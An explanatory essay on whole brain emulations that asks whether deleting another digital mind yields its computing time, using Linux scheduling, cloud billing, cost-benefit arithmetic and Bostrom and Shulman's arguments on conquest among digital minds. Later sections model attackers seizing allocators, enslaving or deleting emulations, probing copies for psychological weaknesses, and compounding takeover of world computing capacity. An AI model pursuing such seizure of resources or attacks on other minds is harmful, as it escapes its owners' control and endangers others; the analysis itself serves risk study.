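# Whether one emulated mind could delete another and take its computing time, and what follows for conflict among digital minds

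## Emulated minds and the computing time they live on

A whole brain emulation, or emulation for short, is a program that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one yet. Writers have asked since at least the 1990s how a society of emulations would work. Part of that question is whether emulations would have reason to destroy one another, since each runs on processor capacity that another could use.

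Suppose two emulated minds, Ann and Ben, run on one machine, and each uses half of its processors. Ann has the administrator's password and can delete Ben, which would free his half. If she would get that half, she has a motive to delete him, because she could then think faster or start a second Ann. If it would go to the next customer in the queue, she would gain nothing she could use. Some writers think the stability of a society of digital minds also depends on whether a mind that deletes another gets its computing time. A digital mind is any mind that runs as software, including an artificial intelligence that doesn't reproduce anyone's brain.

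### Copies, backups and deletion

To make an emulation, one would scan the structure of a particular brain in detail and build a software model from the scan, as Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute explains in *Can software suffer?* (2014). A program that merely talks like the person would not be an emulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues illustrate the difference in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) with a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none, because its behavior would have the same internal causes as the brain's.

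People disagree about whether an emulation would feel anything. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994), who calls emulations "uploads", replies that an emulation would act as if it did either way. Knowing how emulations would act is enough to answer questions about conflict.

Anyone who can read out an emulation's state can copy it to a second machine and run it there while the first keeps running. The two minds are identical at first, then diverge as their experiences differ. A saved state that isn't running is a backup, which can be started on another machine if the original machine is destroyed.

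Deletion ends a running emulation and erases its state from the machine. It is final only if no backup exists elsewhere. An emulation deleted on Thursday with a backup from Monday loses three days of memories. Hanson expects emulations to come to see this as little worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much, because those who dread it would turn down risky but profitable chances to copy themselves and so become rarer. However, a backup can't think or act until it has a machine to run on and someone to pay for it.

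Unlike deletion, pausing keeps an emulation's state, so a paused emulation misses events in the world but loses no memories. Slowing an emulation gives it fewer processor cycles per second, so it experiences less in a day. In Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, Sandberg raises the question of whether an emulation has a right to run in real time so that it can deal properly with people outside. Moving an emulation means sending its state over a communication line, starting it on another machine and erasing the original. Moving and deletion both free the processors on the first machine, so they look the same to whoever controls it. An attacker who wants only the processors could therefore pause Ben or move him to another machine. Deleting him makes sense if the attacker also wants the memory he occupies, or wants to be sure he does not come back.

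### What more computing time buys

An emulation can think faster than a human if it has more computing time than it needs to run at human speed. Hanson imagined, for example, an upload whose seven-millimetre-tall body moves about 260 times as fast as a human body and whose brain keeps up.

The maximum speed is far lower on present hardware. A brain model advances in small steps, typically of 0.1 milliseconds, and all the processors have to finish one step and exchange results before the next can begin. At five times human speed, each step has to fit into 20 microseconds. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the calculations for the neurons alone would take about 11 microseconds per step on a cluster of 20,000 processors. Tenfold speed would allow only 10 microseconds, so the analysis puts the limit at roughly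 fivefold. Beyond that, a single mind could use more computing time only to run copies of itself.

"Computing time" (often "CPU cycles" in the literature) covers more than processor cycles. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the links between chips, rather than processing power, now limit simulations of mammalian brains. On a machine with those limits, pausing an emulation frees very little that another could use until someone moves its state from fast memory to cheaper storage.

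### Why a small loss could be fatal

Copying would make computing time scarce. Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who does not care whether there are more copies of her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy, which would have to start from scratch without the original's job or spouse. The lawyer agrees if she thinks the copy's wages and starting savings would give it a life worth living. If wages are high enough, she agrees even when the copy begins in debt for its own hardware.

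Each copy arrives fully trained and competes for the same work, so wages fall. Lawyers of this kind keep copying themselves until wages reach the lowest level they will accept. Because each can supply any number of copies, a few such lawyers are enough to push wages down this far, provided there are too many of them to collude to keep wages up. Lawyers who demand higher wages lose their jobs, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers end up being copies of one person.

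Selection then lowers the floor itself, because the emulations that multiply are those that value life even when it is hard. Investors seek them out as the most likely to repay a loan, and their outlook spreads as their numbers grow. Hanson thinks the fall could stop if capable emulations no longer found copies worth making at the going wage, or if they became so poor that a further cut would hurt their work too much for them to afford even the lower standard of living. He expects them to give up only what doesn't add enough output to cover its cost, not to end up as poor as possible.

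Hanson gives no formula, but his argument can be put in symbols. Let *w* be what an emulation earns in an hour of computing time, *c* what the hour costs it (loan repayments included) and *m* the smallest surplus it will work for. Copying continues until *w* falls to about *c* + *m*, and selection pushes *m* towards zero. Suppose a thief then takes a fraction *f* of the hours that the emulation has paid for. For each hour paid for, the emulation earns (1 − *f*)*w* but still owes *c*, so it runs at a loss once *f* exceeds *m*/(*c* + *m*). If the surplus is 5 percent of cost, losing one hour in twenty is enough to cause a loss. Once any savings run out, the emulation faces what Hanson calls being "evicted" from its brain and body, meaning that the machine's owner lawfully ends or suspends it because it cannot pay.

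Hanson notes several ways wages might stay higher. Governments could ban or tax copying. A family of copies that decides centrally how many to make could keep its prices well above cost, as software sellers do. The argument also depends on human labour continuing to earn a wage, which is why Hanson begins by supposing that artificial intelligence proves very hard to design and that emulation arrives first.

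### Owning computing time

If the theft of one hour in twenty can kill, it matters what owning an hour means. Ben might hold a lease on half the machine while Ann holds the password. Economists have terms for the difference. Yoram Barzel (2012), in *The property rights model*, calls the ability to enjoy a piece of property an economic right, and what the state assigns to a person a legal right. Foss (2007), in *Barzel on Property Rights*, quotes a definition by Barzel in which the economic right concerns what people "believe they can do", whatever the law entitles them to.

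Barzel and Allen (2023), in *Economic Property Rights*, define an economic property right as a person's ability, "in expected terms", to exercise a choice over a thing, which makes ownership a matter of degree. If Ben has paid for 1,000 hours of computing time and there is a one in ten chance that Ann takes them all, he has an economic right to about 900, even if his lease entitles him to all 1,000. The lease still increases his economic right, because the prospect of a court punishing Ann makes the theft less likely.

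In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) applied the idea to emulations. They judge the technology comparatively safe if "economic property rights in CPU cycles" are essentially enforceable, but think its arrival is more likely to destabilise relations between states if cycles are easy to steal. Hanson expected shared markets and institutions to keep the peace.

The economist Geoffrey Hodgson objects to calling an economic right property. He calls control of a resource possession, and says property requires a right that the law sanctions. Whether Ann profits from erasing Ben depends on possession, so the economists' term causes no confusion there. But Hodgson's distinction is needed to tell eviction from theft, because both leave an emulation without a machine.

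### Where emulation stands

Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for only a few small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues list the worm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. The largest dense reconstruction for the mouse covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest for humans covers a similar volume, in which experts had fully checked 104 of some 16,000 neurons. A 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, built from the fly's wiring diagram, has more than 127,000 neurons and a single adjustable parameter. It agreed with experiment on 91 percent of 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, but it leaves out most of the chemical signalling that modulates a real brain.

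In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. The map has over 166,000 neurons, according to *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* (Tom's Hardware). Within days, people were posting videos of "the fly" playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Patrick Mineault (2026) examined the demos whose source he could find and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the demos do not run the full loop from sensation to movement, and the Beat Saber demo's creator admitted that it was overtrained on a single track.

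Simulations at the scale of a human brain have so far been only feasibility tests. Lu and colleagues ran a model with 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They inferred its wiring from medical scans far too coarse to show single connections, so the model is the size of a human brain but doesn't reproduce any particular person's. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the hardware that an emulation would need, but both of their scenarios omit the lasting changes in synapses that form memories. An emulation built that way could not form new memories, so it could hardly do the work of Hanson's lawyer or keep a contract.

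*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* identifies experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to brain emulation. Models of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons's optimistic guess is that a human brain could be emulated in the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, if a small brain is emulated first. Schons adds that it could take 20 to 50 years longer.

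The forum analysis broadly accepts that timetable and adds a running cost. It estimates that one human emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, and would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Most of those chips would be needed for their memory, to hold the state of the brain's synapses. These are back-of-the-envelope figures, worked out with much help from the AI model Claude, and they assume present-day chips. They are also extremely uncertain, because nobody yet knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation requires. Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave estimates ranging from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second.

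The same author expects other AI to match human abilities well before anyone emulates a human brain. Even with superintelligent help, emulation would probably take at least another year, because laboratory neurons need months to mature and someone has to test the method on mice before scanning a person. An emulation would cost tens to hundreds of times as much as a human for the same amount of thinking, and would be even more expensive compared with AI.

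If that is right, the first step of Hanson's argument fails for early emulations. Their wages would be below their running costs from the start, so nobody would copy them for profit, and the few that existed would depend on a sponsor's money. Competition would instead push the earnings of AI systems down towards their running costs, because owners could keep copying them for as long as one more copy earned more than it cost to run. Much cheaper hardware might make the argument apply to emulations after all, though it would make AI cheaper too.

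Any digital mind therefore raises the questions of who receives freed computing time, whether anyone can steal it and how thin a margin copying leaves. The minds need to be human emulations only for questions that depend on human character, such as how much a copy dreads deletion or how far it trusts others that share its past.

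## What happens to computing time when an emulation is deleted

Unused processor time cannot be saved for later, so a deleted emulation leaves none behind. The allocator gives the time the emulation would have used to something else. The allocator is whatever decides which program runs: an operating system's scheduler, a cloud operator or a market. On present-day systems, deleting a program does not in itself entitle the deleter to any of its time.

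Nobody has built software to divide computing time among emulations. But Linux, the operating system on most cloud servers, and the cloud companies already divide processors among programs owned by strangers. An emulation would probably run on thousands of graphics processors, so the software that manages a whole data centre would divide the time, rather than one machine's operating system. The possible rules for dividing it would still be much the same.

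### How an operating system divides processor time

By default, Linux aims to give equal time to all programs that are ready to run and have the same priority. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *EEVDF Scheduler*, it tracks each program's "lag", which is the time the program was due minus the time it has had. Suppose ten such programs share a processor and are always ready to run, so that each is due 10 milliseconds in every 100. A program that has had only 8 milliseconds has a lag of +2, and one that has had 13 has a lag of −3. The scheduler calculates a deadline for each program whose lag is zero or more, then runs the one with the earliest deadline. If one of the ten programs is terminated, each of the other nine is due about 11.1 milliseconds in every 100.

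An administrator can replace this equality with other rules by sorting programs into control groups, which Linux treats as units when it divides up a machine's resources. The groups form a tree, and each parent group divides its share among its children. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) describes the available rules. An administrator can give each group a weight between 1 and 10,000, and the group then gets time in proportion to its weight. A quota caps a group's time, for example at 10,000 microseconds in every 100,000. A partition reserves particular processors for one group, and programs outside the group can't use them even when they are idle.

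The scheduler divides processor time by weight only among groups that have work to do at that moment. A paused emulation's share already goes to the other groups, so deleting it frees no processor time.

### Ending a program and assigning its time

On Linux, one program can end another by making a system call named "kill" with the target's process number and the signal to send. According to the Linux man-pages' *kill(2)*, the caller needs either a special permission or the same user ID as the target. The call has no field for naming which program should get the target's computing time.

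Changing how much time a program gets requires a different permission. Linux splits the administrator's powers into units, which are listed in the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)*. CAP_KILL lets its holder send signals to any program. CAP_SYS_NICE lets its holder change any program's priority and choose which processors the program runs on. The split is meant to limit the damage if an attacker takes over a program that has only some of these powers.

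Control groups also separate the two powers. An administrator can let a user organise a branch of the tree freely, but Heo warns against letting the user write to the files that set the branch's own share, because those files divide the parent's resources. Whatever the user does inside the branch, the parent's limits still apply to its programs.

Copies of one emulation running under a single user ID could therefore delete one another without special permission, but none could raise its own priority. An administrator with full powers can do both. Ann, who has the administrator's password, can delete Ben and then assign herself his half of the machine. She can't exceed any limit a cloud operator has set for the whole machine.

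### Four cases

The cases below are invented for illustration. A machine has capacity *C*, and *N* emulations each use *C*/*N*. One emulation deletes another, freeing *C*/*N*. The share captured is the fraction of this freed time that goes to the deleter.

**Case 1: proportional shares.** The freed time spreads over the *N* − 1 survivors. Each had *C*/*N* and now has *C*/(*N* − 1), so each gains

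*C*/(*N* − 1) − *C*/*N* = (*C*/*N*) × 1/(*N* − 1).

If the scheduler divides computing time equally among *N* emulations, one that deletes another gets 1/(*N* − 1) of the freed time. With ten emulations, the deleter's share of the machine rises from 10 percent to 11.1 percent, a gain of one ninth of the freed time. With two, the deleter gets all of it, so Ann would get Ben's half by deleting him even if she had no control over the scheduler.

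If the emulations have different weights, the deleter gets a fraction of the freed time equal to its own weight divided by the total weight of the survivors. That fraction also depends on how the administrator has grouped the emulations. Suppose Ann and Ben are the only two members of one group, and eight other emulations run outside it. If Ben is deleted, the group keeps its share, so Ann gets all of his time and the other eight get none.

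When Linux divides computing time equally among programs rather than groups, an emulation would gain more by copying itself than by deleting another. If it were one of ten programs, a copy would give it two of eleven, raising its share from 10 to 18.2 percent. Grouping prevents this gain, because a new program joins the group of the program that started it and shares that group's time. Copying would also take up memory, while deletion would free it.

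Memory doesn't follow the 1/(*N* − 1) rule. Linux gives each group a memory limit and a protected amount instead of dividing memory by weight, so any program still under its limit can claim freed memory. An emulation that knew when Ben's memory would be freed could be ready to claim all of it.

In the second case, each emulation has a fixed quota of computing time. If the quota is 10 percent, the deleter has 10 percent both before and after the deletion, so it captures none of the freed time. The machine's owner can sell that time to someone else. The same holds if each emulation has its own reserved processors.

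However, a quota removes the motive for deletion only if the owner hasn't oversold the machine, and Linux lets an administrator set quotas that add up to more than the machine has. Suppose the owner has sold ten quotas of 15 percent each. When all ten emulations are busy, each gets only about 10 percent, and a deletion raises the survivors to 11.1 percent, just as in case 1. The deleter would gain from each deletion up to the fourth, which would bring it to its quota of 15 percent.

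**Case 3: rented time.** Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual machines, which it calls instances. It charges by the second and stops charging for an instance's use as soon as the instance begins to shut down for good, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance state changes*. The hardware is then available to other customers. Ann could rent it, but she would pay the same price as for any similar machine, so the share captured is zero.

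Ben's absence might very slightly lower the price of computing for Ann and every other customer. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects copying to bid that price up to the level of wages. A new copy would therefore soon take Ben's place, and the price would rise again.

Ben's backers might instead have reserved capacity for him. AWS's *Capacity Reservation pricing and billing* gives the example of a customer who reserves room for 20 machines, runs 15 and also pays for the 5 unused places. If Ann deleted Ben from such a reservation, his backers would go on paying for the empty place and could restart him in it from a backup. According to AWS's *Reserve compute capacity with EC2 On-Demand Capacity Reservations*, customers can share a reservation with another account but can't transfer it. Ann could move into Ben's place only if his backers had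 shared it with her or she had taken over their account.

Customers can also use software that keeps a set number of machines running. AWS's *Troubleshoot instance termination (shutting down)* gives this as the usual reason a new instance launches after someone terminates an old one. The capacity then goes straight back to the victim's account.

In case 4, the deleter controls the allocator and can assign itself the whole *C*/*N*, so the share captured is 1. The deleter could be the machine's owner, the cloud operator or an intruder with the same powers. An owner who charges by the hour loses a customer by deleting Ben, but one who has taken a year's rent in advance could delete him and sell his place again.

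Eckersley and Sandberg's worry about processor cycles that are easy to steal applies most to cases where an attacker seizes the allocator, the software that assigns computing time. How hard that is to do is a question of computer security.

### Proportional shares reward bystanders

When ten emulations run under proportional shares and one deletes another, the deleter gets a ninth of the freed time and alone risks punishment. The eight bystanders get the other eight ninths without taking that risk. Each of them might welcome the deletion but would rather somebody else did it. The motive to delete weakens as more emulations share the machine. With a thousand, the deleter gets about a tenth of one percent of the freed time.

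The survivors could get round this by acting together. If all nine share the effort and the risk, they gain all of Ben's time as a group. Copies of one person might not even need to bargain. If *k* of the survivors count one another's gains as their own, their joint share is *k*/(*N* − 1).

If an attacker deletes *d* emulations at once, it gets 1/(*N* − *d*) of the time they free. On the machine with ten emulations, deleting one neighbour adds 1.1 percentage points to the attacker's share of the machine, while deleting all nine adds 90. Proportional shares therefore discourage killing one neighbour much more than killing all of them.

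### Slowing, pausing or enslaving the victim instead

Someone who controls the allocator can take Ben's time without deleting him. Suppose Ann controls it, and she and Ben each have a weight of 100. If she cut his to 1, she would get about 99 percent of the machine and Ben would run fifty times slower. If he used to run at human speed, one day of his experience would now take about seven weeks.

She could also freeze his control group, which pauses every program in it until someone unfreezes the group. Even an attacker with no control over the scheduler could pause Ben, because the kill call can send a signal that suspends a program instead of ending it. Under proportional shares, a suspended program frees as much processor time as one that has ended.

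Ann might prefer to keep Ben running and take whatever he earns. In the competitive market Hanson describes, this would gain her little, because she could use the same computing time to run a copy of herself, who would earn about as much and wouldn't need guarding. Enslaving Ben makes more sense if he has a skill that no willing worker can match.

Deletion's one practical advantage over all of these is that it clears memory. To clear it without deleting Ben, Ann would have to move his state to cheaper storage, as AWS does when a customer "hibernates" an instance. AWS saves the instance's memory to disk, charges only for storage, and usually restarts the instance later on a different computer. An emulation's state might take up 3 to 5 petabytes. At about $20 per terabyte a month, storing it would cost $60,000 to $100,000 a month, roughly the cost of running the emulation for two hours. Anyone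 with time to make the transfer would therefore save little by deleting Ben, but an intruder who expects to be caught within the hour may not have that time.

Ann might also delete Ben rather than pause him because she fears he will come back. Anyone who regains control of the machine can resume a paused emulation, and Ben could then identify Ann as his attacker. If Ben has a backup, deleting him doesn't prevent his return, but it may erase everything he knew about the attack. Pausing Ben, however, lets Ann demand a ransom, and she may expect a lighter punishment if she can still give him back.

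Even deleting an emulation through the cloud operator's own controls may leave a saved copy. According to AWS's *How instance termination works*, terminating an instance erases its memory, but a setting on each network disk determines whether that disk is deleted too. By default, the disk that the instance starts from is deleted, and any disk the customer attached later is kept. If Ben had saved his state to a disk that was kept, it would serve as a backup. Customers can also turn on a protection that blocks termination, though someone with permission to change the instance's settings can turn it off.

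Deletion is an obvious choice when nobody wants the state again. Shulman imagines saving an emulation when it is at its most alert and starting a copy from that state for each short task. Deleting the copy afterward frees the processors for a fresh one, while storing thousands of nearly identical tired copies would cost money and serve no purpose. This is also case 4, since whoever runs the scheme decides what the freed time is for, but nobody needs to steal anything.

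### When deletion pays

Let *p* be the chance that the attempt succeeds, *s* the share captured and *V* the value of the victim's computing time for as long as the deleter could keep it. Let *K* be the cost of the attempt and *F* the expected penalty, meaning the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. Deletion pays if

*p* × *s* × *V* > *K* + *F*.

Suppose the running cost is $40,000 an hour, within the rough range given earlier, and Ann could keep Ben's time for 24 hours before his backers got it back. Then *V* is $960,000. Suppose she has an even chance of success, the attempt costs $50,000, and she has a one in five chance of paying a $1 million fine. The right-hand side is then $250,000. Apart from the running cost, these numbers are invented.

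| Who gets the freed time | Share captured | Expected gain | Gain minus cost and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten emulations with proportional shares | 1/9 | $53,000 | −$197,000 |
| Three emulations with proportional shares | 1/2 | $240,000 | −$10,000 |
| Two emulations with proportional shares | 1 | $480,000 | +$230,000 |
| Fixed quotas, not oversold | 0 | $0 | −$250,000 |
| Rented time that returns to the market | 0 | $0 | −$250,000 |
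| Ann controls the allocator | 1 | $480,000 | +$230,000 |

The table uses the same chance of success for Ann in every row, but taking over an allocator, as she does in the last row, is probably harder than ending one program. If that halves her chance to one in four, her expected gain falls to $240,000 and the attack no longer pays.

How long Ann can keep Ben's computing time matters just as much. If she controls the allocator and has a 50% chance of success, she breaks even after twelve and a half hours. With ten emulations and proportional shares, she would need almost five days. Ben's backers can therefore make deletion unprofitable by recovering his machine quickly, even if they can't prevent the attack. Restarting him elsewhere from a backup would limit his loss but leave Ann with his old processors.

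The value of $40,000 an hour holds if Ann would otherwise have rented that time or can sell it. If she can only use the time to think, it is worth what the extra thinking earns, which is probably less for an early emulation. A thief might earn more by selling the hours to someone who runs other kinds of AI.

If emulation were cheaper, an attacker would gain less from each victim. At $40 an hour, a day of Ben's computing time would be worth $960, and an even chance of getting it would be worth $480. An attack that cost $50,000 would then need at least 105 victims to break even, before counting any penalty. That might not be hard if one software flaw let an attacker into thousands of machines.

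The condition also leaves out every motive except computing time. If Ben competes with Ann for the same clients, deleting him may bring her some of his business whatever happens to his processors. If *B* is the value of such benefits, deletion is worthwhile when *p* × (*s* × *V* + *B*) > *K* + *F*. Quotas and rental contracts can reduce *s* to zero without reducing *B*.

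## The case that stealable computing time makes conflict likely

Quotas and rental contracts can remove the gain from deleting another mind, but only while the allocator follows them. An intruder who controls the allocator can ignore both, so the risk of conflict depends heavily on how well people can secure computers. Eckersley and Sandberg worry that processor cycles may be easy to steal, and they link the dangers of emulation to the balance of power between attackers and defenders in computer security.

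*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* includes a scenario titled "The Attacker Always Wins", according to a thread linking to the paper on the forum of the science-fiction project Orion's Arm. The person who started the thread adds that the danger could be even worse if other kinds of AI arrive first, since a highly competent AI would probably find it fairly easy to hack or enslave an emulation.

### Early emulation on slow processors

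Eckersley and Sandberg broadly think that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its impact more gradual. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) gives an idea of how much the timing might matter. In Sandberg's model, an emulation needs enough computing power, a budget to buy it, a scanner that can capture a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working program. He drew dates and costs at random from his own guesses 100,000 times and recorded which requirement was met last.

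Computing power was the last requirement to be met in 56 percent of the runs that produced an emulation. People would then have plenty of warning, because emulations of smaller animals would already work, and a million dollars would buy enough computing power for one human emulation at most. Neuroscience came last in 35 percent. In those runs the breakthrough could come suddenly, after a long period of little apparent progress, and a million dollars might buy enough computing power for hundreds of emulations at once, or for a very fast one. In a few runs the number of emulations went far into the billions, though Sandberg is unsure how plausible those runs are.

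Slow processors also limit what a thief could do with stolen ones. In *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, Grace (2016) estimated how many human-level minds someone could run after seizing every computer in the world. Using the median of the published estimates of the brain's computing power, she got between about a hundred and a thousand, roughly the workforce of a project that spends a few hundred million dollars a year on wages. The estimates she drew on differ by twelve orders of magnitude, and the world has far more hardware now. But if an emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, as estimated earlier, a thief who seized a million of those chips could still run only 25 to 100 emulations.

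However, slow processors don't weaken the motive for any single theft, because the more an emulation costs to run, the more its computing time is worth to a thief. Early emulations would be few but well worth robbing. Starting early would still help, because people would have time to notice the thefts and secure the machines before there were millions of emulations to lose.

That advantage may no longer be available. The experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) do not expect emulations soon. They expect that emulations, if ever created, will come in the distant future, after AI has reached human-level generality, or both. Hardware would probably be much faster by then. If experimental data is still the main barrier, as it is today, scanning or neuroscience will be the last requirement met, and in Sandberg's model either case could lead to a sudden flood of emulations.

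Hurrying the research would also create risks that a comparison between early and late emulation leaves out. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody can reach a whole emulation without first making partial ones, which would give AI developers dangerous capabilities. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* points out that emulations might not remove the risks of other AI, so society could face two dangerous transitions instead of one. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether speeding up emulation would be good overall. Its doubts are more about AI than about theft, but anyone who wanted early emulation in order to make theft less dangerous would have to accept the AI risks too.

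### Scanning first and publishing openly

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would exist at the start. Sandberg's model helps to explain why. If scanning is the last step, the first few people scanned may become the templates for a great many copies. If scanning comes earlier, laboratories could have stored scans of many people by the time somebody learns to run them, and the first emulations would be more varied.

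This advice can conflict with the wish for a gradual start, because scanning before understanding could make neuroscience the last requirement, and a breakthrough would then come without warning. Both wishes are satisfied only if computing power arrives last, so that the scans and the neuroscience are ready before machines are fast enough to run the scans.

Eckersley and Sandberg think that publishing the methods and software would make emulation safer if computers can be made secure, but that openness may be more dangerous if insecurity is "deep and unavoidable". Open software would let many countries and companies run emulations, so none would have a long lead, but it would also let anyone who broke into other people's computers run emulations on them. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively expect that computers can be secured, so they recommend open science and open-source code.

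In August 2015 Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gave an interview about the security of AI systems. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015) reports that he believed truly secure systems would need hardware rebuilt from the ground up. This is compatible with the hope expressed in the paper, since such a rebuilding might make today's insecure computers secure. Until then, though, the paper's reasoning gives some support to keeping emulation software closed.

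### Conquest that leaves the hardware intact

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, explain why whole countries, like individual thieves, might be tempted to steal computing time. An invader who massacres a human population also destroys the country's production, because nobody is left to do the work. But an attacker who hacks or replaces a population of digital minds can leave the hardware running and take over its production by filling the machines with minds of its own.

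If Hanson's account of wages is right, an attacker has more to gain from seizing computing time. If copying has pushed an emulation's surplus down to 5 percent of what its computing time costs, about 95 percent of its income pays for that time. Whoever seizes the machines therefore gets nearly all the income of the emulations running on them. In a country of humans, most income goes to workers, and a conqueror can tax it only while the workers are alive and reasonably cooperative.

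A conqueror would have a reason to replace the old population with copies of its own loyal workers, even though leaving the population alone and collecting rent would serve just as well for ordinary purposes. The old population would have to be guarded because it would want its machines back, and the copies would need no guarding. A human conqueror tempted to do the same has to wait a generation for settlers to replace the people he kills, while a digital one only has to start the copies.

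The attacker need not lose the victims' skills either. Bostrom and Shulman note that a group of copies may live off the intellectual property they embody, and that a state's wealth might consist largely of such property. One act of piracy, which they observe would amount to kidnapping, could take it all. An attacker could steal saved copies of the best engineers before deleting everyone, then run the engineers under guard or study what they knew.

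A foreign intruder may control a data centre's allocator, but the building is still in the victim's territory, where somebody can pull out the cables. Until the intruder also controls the building, it has stolen some hours of computing time without conquering anything. Bostrom and Shulman's argument is therefore strongest in an economy where robots do the guarding and repairs, because an attacker could take over the robots by the same means as the computers. They explicitly include robotic infrastructure among the things that a cyberattack could transfer.

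The two authors also expect less stability if it becomes harder to tell who carried out a cyberattack. In the earlier example, Ann faced a one in five chance of a $1 million fine, and deleting one of two neighbours on a three-emulation machine would have brought her a small expected loss. If her chance of paying the fine fell to one in fifty, the same deletion would bring an expected profit of $170,000.

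Digital attackers may also have the advantage of hitting many targets at once, since millions of machines can share one flaw. Much of the expected damage might then come from rare disasters. If so, a long peaceful period would be weak evidence of safety, because it would look the same whether or not the machines shared an undiscovered flaw.

Digital minds copied from the same person can share a psychological flaw. Someone who steals a copy of an emulation can experiment on it in private and restart it from the same state after every failure. Bostrom and Shulman expect that the thief could use such experiments to find psychological weaknesses and perfect an attack that works on every copy of that person. If most contract lawyers are copies of one woman, as Hanson thinks possible, a threat or lie that works on her works on most of the profession. Copies that have led different lives for years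 would presumably be less alike, though nobody knows by how much.

None of this is a forecast of war. Bostrom and Shulman offer their propositions "very tentatively", and they suggest in the same paper that digital minds could enforce permanent treaties.

### Many upheavals in one lifetime

Digital minds could also speed up history. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and expropriations happen as often in digital time as they historically have in human time, a person would have to live through an implausible number of them in a normal human lifespan.

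Suppose, purely for illustration, that a society suffers one upheaval in every 50 years of its members' experience, and that each person has a 99 percent chance of surviving each one with life and property intact. A human who lives for 80 years among other humans can expect 1.6 upheavals and has a 98 percent chance of coming through them all. If the same human lived among digital minds running at five times human speed, roughly the limit estimated for present hardware, they could expect 8 upheavals and would have a 92 percent chance. At a hundred times human speed, they could expect 160 and would have a 20 percent chance. To restore the 98 percent chance, the fast society would have to go 5,000 years of its own time between upheavals, about the length of recorded history.

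Fast minds would not notice anything unusual. An emulation running at a hundred times human speed lives through 80 years of experience in under ten months and meets 1.6 upheavals in that time, the same number its human ancestors met in 80 years. The danger falls on slower minds, meaning biological humans and any emulation that cannot afford to run fast. Fast minds might therefore have little reason of their own to work for a more lasting peace.

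Some causes of upheaval would not speed up just because digital minds think faster. Armies still have to cross land, and a new power station takes as long to build however fast its designers think. But an attack through a network has few physical steps, so theft of computing time is among the kinds of conflict most likely to run at digital speed. This is another reason to think enforceable ownership matters more to digital minds than to us.

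### How theft could spread through a market

Theft could drive out honest emulations without anybody planning a conquest. Suppose Ann steals one hour of computing time for every hour she rents. She earns two hours' wages for each hour of rent, so she can afford to pay almost twice as much rent as an honest emulation, whose wages barely cover its rent. She uses her profits to rent time for copies of herself, who also steal. As the copies multiply, they bid up the price of computing time. Honest emulations then fall behind on their rent and face eviction, even if nobody has stolen from them.

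An honest emulation whose rivals steal computing time can either start stealing too or disappear. Bostrom and Shulman warn that unregulated evolution may lead to bad results, because it favours whatever reproduces best in the very short run, regardless of what governments and voters want. Unpunished theft would be a clear example of behaviour favoured in this way. It could spread from a few thieves, who need not be unusually malicious, if there were enough copying.

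### How conquest could compound

Seized machines can help to seize others. Imagine a holder with one thousandth of the world's computing capacity, and let each unit of capacity that it holds seize one equal unit in every round. Its holdings double each round, so after *n* rounds its share is

2ⁿ/1000.

After five rounds it has 3.2 percent, which might not worry anyone much. After eight it has 25.6 percent, and after nine it has 51.2 percent, more than everyone else combined. Starting with less delays this by surprisingly few rounds. A holder that started with one millionth of the total would pass half after 19 rounds.

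The example is invented, and it makes a number of assumptions:

- Every unit can attack in every round, and every attack succeeds.
- The attacker captures all of the computing time it frees, so it must be taking over allocators and not merely deleting neighbours.
- A seized unit is ready to attack in the next round.
- The attacker loses nothing to counter-attacks, repairs or the police.
- Nobody else is seizing machines, and nobody builds new ones.
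- The attacker's copies all remain loyal to it.

The third assumption would be absurd for an ordinary army, which can't turn a captured town into soldiers overnight. It is more reasonable for software because, as Oesterheld points out in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, one can copy an emulation any number of times. But if an emulation's state fills 3 to 5 petabytes, as estimated earlier, sending a copy over a single 100-gigabit-per-second line takes about three to five days. Nine rounds would then take around a month, long enough for many people to notice. A thief could be much quicker by using many lines, or by attacking with ordinary hacking programs and sending the emulations later.

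Attacks that succeed only some of the time slow the growth but do not stop it. Let *a* be the number of units that each unit held seizes in a round, and *r* the fraction of its holdings that the attacker loses in a round. A holder that starts with one thousandth then has a share of

(1 + *a* − *r*)ⁿ/1000

after *n* rounds, for as long as there are enough targets left.

| Net growth per round (*a* − *r*) | Rounds needed to pass half |
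|---|---|
| 100 percent | 9 |
| 50 percent | 16 |
| 10 percent | 66 |
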